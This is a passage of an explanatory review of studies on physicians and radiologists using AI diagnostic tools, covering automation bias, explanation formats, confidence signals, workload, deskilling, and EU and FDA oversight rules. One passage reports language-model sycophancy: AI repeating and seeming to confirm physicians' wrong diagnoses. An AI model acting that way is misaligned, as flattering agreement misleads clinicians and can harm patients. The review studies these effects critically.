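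The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a short answer, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, with a brief justification for each
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis

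The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected. In the table, "following the list" means giving the list's first diagnosis. The table gives ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
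| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the radiologists without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians judge whether an answer is correct. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the short answer does not, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often in the short-answer and step-by-step formats.

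### Where the gain came from

The researchers produced each format with a separate request to GPT-4, and the model gave more correct diagnoses when they asked it to explain its steps. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed about 88.9% of the correct short answers and 92.4% of the correct step-by-step ones. The share of all cases in which a radiologist agreed with a correct AI was therefore

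short answer: 0.75 × 0.889 = 66.7%

step by step: 0.80 × 0.924 = 73.9%

The step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than the other group. About 4.5 of those points came from the AI being right more often, and the rest from radiologists following its correct answers more often. Both groups gained about the same amount from correcting the AI's mistakes.

Spitzer and colleagues checked whether the AI's accuracy explained their result. They still found a benefit from the step-by-step format after adjusting for accuracy in a statistical model. But the benefit was no longer significant when they used only cases on which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. Judging from the percentages, only eight cases seem to have remained in this comparison, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

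The list protected radiologists least from errors, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. MCML's *Medical Diagnoses* (2026), from a Munich research centre involved in the study, suggests that a list can seem to cover every possibility and so discourage doctors from looking further. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. If radiologists had always chosen it in those three cases, they would have followed the wrong first diagnosis at most 57% of the time. The AI also made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format, and the mistakes in the lists may have been harder to spot.

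### More correct answers, fewer errors caught

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a visual explanation, a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the score most. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the score. But they overruled fewer of the wrong predictions, 50.8% compared with 57.7% for the score-only group.

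The table applies these rates to 1,000 films with a fairly accurate AI and a much worse one.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong on 100 films** | | |
| Correct final answers | 709 | 790 |
| AI errors that radiologists let through | 42 | 49 |
| **AI wrong on 400 films** | | |
| Correct final answers | 665 | 696 |
| AI errors that radiologists let through | 169 | 197 |

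Heatmaps raise total accuracy in both cases even though radiologists catch fewer of the AI's errors, as in the earlier example of a more autonomous AI. At these rates, heatmaps would lower accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 58% of films. This threshold applies if radiologists behave the same way with the worse AI, but they might become warier.

The gain in following correct predictions was statistically significant, but the researchers did not report a significance test for the fall in overruling incorrect ones. That fall may be due to chance, since the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 films (two missed lesions and three false alarms).

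The extra errors may also have been less dangerous than missed lesions. Both groups recognised 90.4% of the films with lesions, so the heatmaps did not reduce the number found and probably led to unnecessary follow-up scans instead. The AI alone recognised five of the seven films with lesions. Even if the radiologists agreed with it on all five, they must have caught about two-thirds of the lesions it missed.

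The same researchers tested heatmaps on 48 Siemens factory workers who were checking circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps made the workers more likely to follow correct predictions (from 93.5% to 98.6%) and to overrule wrong ones (from 86.4% to 96.9%). The workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each image, so they could quickly see whether a highlighted part was defective. Radiologists have no picture of the patient's lungs without a lesion, so even when a heatmap shows them where to look, they still have to decide what the shadow is.

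This difference may help explain why research on explanations has had mixed results. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explainable AI does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study did not look at explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

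A general warning about AI errors might make people check more carefully, even though it contains no information about the specific case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments, the first with 175 university students and the others with 198 and 243 online participants. They did not recruit clinicians, and the medical task was fictitious.

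Participants imagined diagnosing an invented disease from tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for the first 60 samples, and participants then classified 25 more without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60. All ten had the same mixture of colours, which was close enough to even to need some attention but easy to classify correctly.

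The table shows how often participants misclassified samples with this mixture. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
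| General warning about AI errors | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| General warning about AI errors | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The warnings seemed to work in the first two experiments. But in the third, which repeated the second with an added group that never had AI, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made eight times as many errors on these samples as people without AI. Yet about 85% of them said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations, and on average they estimated the error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%.

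Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. This advice is easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group that was told neither figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

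They also argue that warnings stop people from repeating the AI's mistakes after it is removed. In the third experiment, unwarned participants did significantly worse after the AI was removed than participants who had never had it, while warned participants did not. However, the difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant either.

Such warnings have not been proven to help clinicians. In this task, anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong, so a warning only had to make people look. A radiologist who looks again at an ambiguous mammogram may still not know whether to believe the AI. Warnings could also lead clinicians to reject correct recommendations. Participants in this easy task rarely did so, with or without a warning, but clinicians with harder cases might do so more often. The readers in Aachen, for example, knew that their AI was a work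 in progress, and they changed many entries that were already correct.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

A case-specific signal can show physicians which recommendation to doubt. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested one after their earlier trial in Pakistan, in which flawed advice lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

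Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the flawed recommendations. Physicians in one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation. The trial's registration describes how the traffic light worked. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

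- red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and the three models' ratings are 95%, 90% and 70%. The average rating is 85%, which is below 90%, so the light is red. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning, to discourage physicians from accepting the recommendation without checking it.

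Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is better evidence for clinical use than the warning experiments, because the participants were physicians and the cases were medical. The score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting correct recommendations more readily when the light was orange or green. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure, though the light is the more likely cause because only it changed from case to case.

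### When the signal is wrong

A confidence signal can make physicians less likely to catch the errors it doesn't flag. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, and a physician catches half of these errors without a signal. When a signal marks low-confidence cases in red, she checks those closely and the others less carefully, so she catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest.

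If the light is red for 16 of the 20 errors, she catches about 15. That is more than she would catch without the light, even though she now misses most of the four unmarked errors and would have caught two of them before. If the light is red for only five of the 20, she catches seven or eight, which is fewer than without the light. At these rates, the light has to mark at least 43% of the errors for her to catch more with it than without it.

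The light may also turn red for correct recommendations. If it does so for eight of the 80, one red light in three is a false alarm, even with the better signal. The physician may reject good advice in some of these cases or learn to take red less seriously.

The traffic light in the trial may have worked better than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors. A second language model can often spot a finding added to a recommendation that isn't in the patient's notes. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may have learned the same misconception and rate the answer highly. Using GPT-5.1 as one of the three judges makes this more likely, since it would be rating advice from the same model.

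Physicians can also unintentionally influence the signal. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI appeared to repeat physicians' own diagnoses. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* points out that when such a diagnosis is wrong, the AI's stated confidence may seem to confirm it. One safeguard proposed for testing is to ask the model to challenge the assumptions in the question.

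### Trusting an answer less and accepting it anyway

Explanations and warnings that lower physicians' trust in wrong answers may not lead them to reject more of those answers. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The first four recommendations were correct. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust then fell from 5.4 on the fourth recommendation to 3.6 on the fifth, which was wrong. Participants gave these ratings before learning that it was wrong, so many seem to have sensed a problem, but 16 of the 34 still accepted it.

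Part of the explanation may be that participants had to either accept or reject each recommendation. Someone whose trust falls from high to moderate may still think the AI is more likely right than wrong. The averages also don't show how each person's trust related to their decision. Some participants may have trusted the fifth recommendation completely and accepted it, while others distrusted and rejected it. Choudhury and colleagues therefore do not claim that individuals recognised errors and accepted them anyway. They also did not verify participants' professional credentials, and half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case.

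By contrast, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied a display meant to increase trust. Three physicians reviewed answers to 315 cases with images, mostly from exams and textbooks. One set of answers came from OpenAI's o3 model, which could search the literature, examine parts of an image and use clinical calculators, with each step visible. The others came from o3 without these tools and from the older GPT-4o.

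In one case, a 24-year-old woman with asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it again started with adenosine, then searched the guidelines, found that the drug can cause severe breathing problems in people with asthma, and switched to verapamil. A physician could follow the change and check the guideline.

The physicians judged the reasoning with visible tools more trustworthy in 84% of cases, most often because it cited guidelines or other literature. But the final answers given with this reasoning were correct in only 35% of cases. When these answers were wrong, the physicians still ranked them above the other two models' answers 24% of the time. The rate for o3 without tools was 27%, so visible tool use did not greatly reduce this misplaced trust.

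These rankings are a poor substitute for real decisions. The physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so ranking an answer first does not mean they would have used it on a patient. The version with tools was also correct more often than the version without them (35% vs. about 22%), so the physicians may have preferred it for its better answers rather than its visible steps.

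Seeing the reasoning steps sometimes discouraged the physicians from favoring the AI's answer. They rejected the reasoning in 50 cases, usually because it was circular or misapplied the retrieved evidence, and ranked the final answer first in only one of those cases.

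## Workload, job satisfaction and skills

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and explanations and warnings give physicians more to read. But AI can also remove work they would rather not do, so whether it makes the job easier depends on which tasks it takes over.

### Less strain from writing notes

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that measured clinicians' mental workload or burnout with established questionnaires. The studies covered 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Three tested AI for medical images, and three tested decision support. One tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, and one tested an app meant to reduce burnout among nurses.

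The researchers pooled results only for tools that draft text. The first four effects in the table are in standard deviations, so −1.29 means the average rating fell by 1.29 times the typical spread in the ratings.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 2 | −1.29 | −3.64 to 1.07 |
| Time pressure (NASA-TLX) | 2 | −1.46 | −2.81 to −0.11 |
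| Effort (NASA-TLX) | 2 | −1.29 | −2.16 to −0.42 |
| Time spent on notes | 2 | −0.24 | −1.10 to 0.61 |
| Work exhaustion, in points | 3 | −0.35 | −0.58 to −0.12 |
| Odds of burnout, as a ratio | 3 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 |

The burnout result corresponds to about 180 fewer burnt-out clinicians per 1,000. Gong and colleagues label all six results as effects of AI scribes, but one of the three studies of work exhaustion tested the message-reply tool.

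The intervals are wide mainly because there are few studies. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, but the researchers' more cautious method extends it 12.71 standard errors when there are only two studies. With the conventional method, the interval for mental demand would have been −1.65 to −0.93. The uncertain result is therefore weak evidence that scribes fail to reduce mental demand.

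Effects may also vary between hospitals. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, runs from 0.06 to 3.82 for the odds ratio of burnout. Burnout could therefore fall sharply or rise at a hospital that introduces a scribe.

Seven of the 13 scribe studies compared clinicians before and after they got the tool, without a control group, and most participants were volunteers. The largest study enrolled 1,430 clinicians, but its burnout figures (50.6% before and 29.4% after) come from the 265 who completed both surveys. Clinicians who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

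A randomised trial of 238 physicians compared two AI scribes with usual practice. Physicians rated their workload lower with either scribe, but only one scribe reduced the time they spent on notes, by 9.5%.

### Why easier notes do not mean easier checking

The results for AI that interprets images or advises on decisions were mixed, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. After a children's emergency department introduced AI alerts for sepsis, staff workload scores rose from 43 to 57. Radiologists using AI to read prostate scans reported no significant change in workload, but their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a simulation of emergency blood transfusion, workload scores were lower with a decision tool (57.1) than with paper guidance (64.5).

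An AI scribe types the note for the doctor, who can check it against the conversation she has just had. If a note takes six minutes to write and two to check, she saves four. Suppose a scan also takes six minutes to read, and an AI reports that it is clear. To check this properly, she has to search the whole scan herself, which still takes six minutes. She saves time only by searching less thoroughly, and she may then miss something the AI also missed.

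A fall in workload could mean that the AI's output was easy to check or that physicians had stopped checking it. None of the 21 studies directly measured the effort of checking or the tendency to trust AI too much. Gong and colleagues conclude that it remains unknown whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or shifts it from writing to verification.

### Two surveys of radiologists with opposite results

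Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, found only two studies that directly examined AI use and burnout among radiologists, both of them surveys in China.

*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists. Burnout affected 42.9% of those who used AI regularly or consistently and 37.3% of those who used it rarely or never. But the regular users also worked longer hours and read more images. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them similar, the rates were 40.9% and 38.6%.

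Burnout was more common among radiologists who used AI more often. The association was not significant among those with a low workload or a high acceptance of AI. AI use may cause burnout, but overworked departments may also adopt AI sooner, and weighting can adjust only for differences that the survey measured.

The other survey covered radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals. Radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns how often radiologists use AI and the other how long they have used it. AI might be tiring at first and helpful later, or burnt-out radiologists might leave before they have used it for long.

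Parikh and Lexa consider the evidence inconclusive. They point to the different lengths of AI use, to a burnout questionnaire that is less well validated in China than in the United States, and to possible differences between countries in working conditions and the consequences of errors. Both surveys also measured burnout only once, so neither can show whether AI use changed it.

They also reviewed AI's effects on known causes of burnout, such as workload and lack of control, and the evidence did not show an overall improvement. In an earlier review of AI in medical imaging, about two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported savings, but the pooled analyses showed no significant reduction in time. AI can also create tasks, as when radiologists explain in their reports why they disagree with an AI's false alarm. Some now do this partly because they worry about liability if they miss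 something the AI marked.

If AI does save time, managers decide how that time is used. *Between automation and alienation* (2026) warns that they may respond by raising productivity targets.

### More patients per specialist hour in Bangladesh

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor's review. The trial took place at a clinic in Rangpur, Bangladesh, whose three retina specialists could not see all the patients who sought care.

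The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to two arrangements. Each day, the AI examined patients who had diabetes but no symptoms or history of diabetic eye disease. On 51 days, those it cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, everyone saw a specialist whatever the AI had found. The table covers all patients with diabetes, including those not eligible for the AI.

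| | AI result used | AI result not used |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that involved a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Visits completed by AI alone | 331 | 0 |
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Specialist visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, daily average | 1.59 | 1.14 |

Productivity rose by 40%, but the specialists did not see patients with diabetes any faster. The gain came from the 331 visits that the AI completed alone, so its value depends on the AI's accuracy. Judged against human graders' readings, the AI caught 93.9% of cases of disease and cleared 84.0% of patients who did not have the disease. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

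The result applies most directly to clinics with a queue, where waiting patients can immediately take the free places. In a clinic with fixed appointments, the specialists might finish earlier instead.

### The patients who are left

A human grader scored the severity of each participant's eye disease, with zero for no disease or mild disease. The average score was 2.80 for participants who still needed a specialist after the AI examination, compared with 1.06 for participants on the days when everyone saw a specialist.

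The rise is mostly arithmetic. If the average score is *m* and the AI removes a share *s* of patients who all score zero, the average among the rest is

*m* / (1 − *s*).

On days when the clinic used the AI's result, the average for all participants was 0.949 and the AI cleared 67% of them. The formula gives about 2.9, close to the observed 2.80. The specialists no longer saw most of the healthy patients, though patients overall were no sicker than before.

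Abramoff and colleagues also report that specialist productivity, adjusted for the severity of patients' disease, rose by a factor of 2.65. This figure is too high because they applied the average of 2.80 to all 858 patients the specialists saw on those days, although only 163 of them had first gone through the AI examination.

The change in patients matters for how managers measure workload. Suppose a specialist sees 30 patients a day, of whom 20 need five minutes and 10 need fifteen. The work takes 250 minutes. If AI handles the 20 quick patients, the specialist's work falls to 150 minutes. But if the clinic keeps its target of 30 and fills the 20 free places with patients who need fifteen minutes, the work rises to 450 minutes.

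All three specialists in Rangpur agreed that the AI saved time and let them concentrate on appropriate patients. This shows they liked the arrangement, but the trial did not measure mental workload. MASAI's reduction in screen reading does not measure mental workload either.

Radiologists might have other reasons to want to keep routine cases. Parikh and Lexa argue that normal films remind radiologists what healthy anatomy looks like and help them teach trainees. Many American radiologists also earn more by reading more scans, with little allowance for difficulty, so losing quick cases could reduce their pay.

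### Expected and measured effects on autonomy and satisfaction

Much of the research on physician autonomy is based on people imagining the effects of AI. Grosser and colleagues found only seven qualitative studies for their 2025 review, and only one had deliberately recruited physicians who had used medical AI. In the others, participants saw descriptions or videos of possible systems.

Participants in all seven studies thought AI could save time, but in three they also expected extra work from entering data, correcting errors or training. Five studies reported fears that AI would weaken physicians' control over clinical decisions, and four reported hopes that it would strengthen that control, for example by confirming a less experienced doctor's judgement. No study examined control over earnings.

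For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps by itself, such as arranging referrals and follow-up appointments. The participants expected less paperwork but more supervision, and thought they would remain responsible for what the AI did. One physician thought that losing routine work could make the job more meaningful. A nurse worried about still having to think about the system after work because it kept running, and said, "You are never fully 'done' anymore".

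Physicians' satisfaction may depend on which tasks the AI takes over. In Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, an intensive care physician described diagnosis as "mentally challenging detective work" that made the profession rewarding. An AI that took over paperwork would leave physicians more time for diagnosis, while one that made the diagnosis might take that work away. Bienefeld and colleagues predict that physicians would keep most of their problem-solving if AI only made suggestions, because judging those suggestions takes expertise. They based this prediction on observations and interviews in intensive care units, not on a trial of AI.

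Liu and colleagues surveyed radiologists about their current jobs. After weighting, about 78% reported having autonomy and 65% found their work meaningful, whether or not they regularly used AI. This is some evidence that using AI does not greatly reduce either, but the survey recorded how often radiologists used AI, not how much it decided for them.

Intention to use the tool increased in the experiment with a more autonomous explainable AI, but this does not measure job satisfaction. In their low ratings, the EMG physicians were likewise judging an awkward drafting system rather than their jobs as a whole. To measure the effect of AI autonomy on job satisfaction, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to more or less autonomous systems and ask about their jobs after months of use.

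### Colonoscopies without AI after AI arrived

Months of using AI could also change what physicians can do without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works.

The researchers examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such AI at the end of 2021. The centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist. The study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed them.

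The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after statistical adjustment.

Random assignment makes it less likely that doctors saved AI for the difficult patients, but it does not make the patients before and after comparable. Sánchez points out that changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation or other trends could explain the fall. Regression to the mean is another possibility, since unusually high rates tend to fall by themselves and the researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. Doctors in those centres may also have had more skill to lose.

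Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the AI's marks, and so searched less actively when none appeared. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected over-reliance was partly responsible. Such a habit might disappear soon after the AI was removed.

### No clear loss in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

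| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients during the period studied, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, which would fit a temporary change in habits. But the Norwegian study could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained many months of ordinary practice during the study, which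 could have hidden a decline, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A loss limited to smaller polyps would not have appeared in the results.

### How lost skill would let more AI errors through

When an AI misses an abnormality, the doctor can correct the error only by finding it without the AI's help. Suppose 100 patients have adenomas and the AI marks them in 80. If the doctor accepts every correct mark and finds adenomas in 70% of the other 20 patients, 94 patients get the right result. If her own detection rate falls to 55%, 91 patients do.

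The total hardly changes, so the hospital may not notice that the number of patients with missed adenomas has risen from six to nine. The loss would be much more obvious if the AI stopped working, because she would then find adenomas in 55 patients instead of 70. She also needs skill to recognise false alarms, when the AI marks a harmless area.

Neither colonoscopy study measured how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes, so this consequence is an inference. It is plausible because finding an adenoma that the AI has missed requires much the same searching as finding one without AI. A hospital could check for a decline by having its doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI and tracking their detection rates.

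## What the experiments mean for human oversight rules

Rules on medical AI in Europe and the United States rely on clinicians to notice when the software is wrong. In the experiments, clinicians caught some errors easily and missed many others, so the same rule may protect patients when clinicians use one tool but do little to protect them when clinicians use another.

### What European law requires

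Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes AI in many medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
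- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

These requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Those products include medical devices, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

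Article 14's only requirement on automation bias is that overseers can remain aware of it, and awareness seems to be weak protection. Vicente and Matute's warnings did not reliably reduce errors, and flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law focuses on manufacturers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a manufacturer can display a warning, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist has to read in an hour.

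Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch or require a person to approve every medical output. It does generally require at least two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

### When American regulators leave the checking to physicians

In the United States, a physician's ability to check software helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. By law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in non-binding guidance:

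- it does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgement
- it enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software

The FDA still regulates AI that reads X-rays or mammograms as a medical device. It also regulates software for urgent decisions this way, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons. The FDA cites automation bias here, which it expects to increase in emergencies. But a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results could avoid regulation as a device if it explains the basis for its suggestions.

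The last criterion concerns what physicians are able to review, not how well they review it. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and says that some may need to run usability tests. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could check the AI's citations, yet they usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Software could plausibly meet the criterion and still mislead physicians in this way.

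In its guidance, the FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options instead of a single directive, but it does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. Lists of options are not clearly safer. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed a wrong AI diagnosis much more often when it came first in a list of five than when it was the only answer given.

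The rules for generative AI in medical devices are still under discussion, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about them. The paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year.

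### The argument for removing the physician

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues challenge the assumption that a physician's check makes AI safer. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better than people at a task, they say, a human who tries to correct it will probably make the results worse. They expect more tasks to reach this point as AI improves and physicians lose skills. By 2030, they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, maybe many, clinical workflows.

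Two of the four authors have a financial interest in this future. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The other two are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler.

Emanuel and colleagues' main evidence about combining people with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people alone did better than AI, but when AI alone did better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's own. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. They blame part of this on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override an algorithm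 even after learning that it is more accurate. The readers in Aachen behaved this way, as did Küper and colleagues' dermatologists.

The essay also cites studies that compare AI directly with physicians. In one, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the correct diagnosis on 56 difficult cases roughly four times as often as physicians did, at a 19.1% lower cost per case, according to Medical Economics. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which probably put them at a disadvantage. Oversight rules also depend on how physicians perform when they check the AI, which the study did not test.

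### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases with two possible answers. A physician overrules its correct answers at a rate *a* and its wrong answers at a rate *b*. She rescues (1 − *p*)·*b* of all cases and spoils *p*·*a* of them, so she improves on the AI only if

*b* / *a* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a physician has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one for her overrides to correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. A physician whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the AI improves.

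In the chest X-ray heatmap experiment, radiologists who saw the heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions and 17.9% of its correct ones. At these rates, their review would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 26% of films. This AI was wrong on only 10%, so it would have been more accurate by itself.

The EMG physicians, by contrast, brought poor AI drafts up to their usual standard, so removing the physicians would have been a serious mistake.

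### What accuracy on simulated cases leaves out

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. A simulated case contains only what its writers put in, while a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or have a problem nobody thought to simulate. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), published by Nature Medicine, simulation studies do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

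Better performance on a task may also fail to improve patients' health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This result is a good reason to measure health outcomes, but a weaker argument for keeping physicians in charge. The AI in that trial was supporting clinicians, so Emanuel and colleagues could reply that AI alone might have done better.

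Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, even though some errors cause more harm than others. In the heatmap experiment, the AI alone missed two of the seven films with lesions and raised three false alarms. The radiologists with heatmaps missed an average of about 0.7 lesions but raised almost ten false alarms. They were less accurate overall, but they would have been the better choice if preventing one missed lesion is worth more than about five false alarms. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study treated a missed abnormality as only about twice as bad as a false alarm, which favours the AI, but the ratio could be much higher for a lung cancer. The comparison is also very uncertain because only seven films had lesions.

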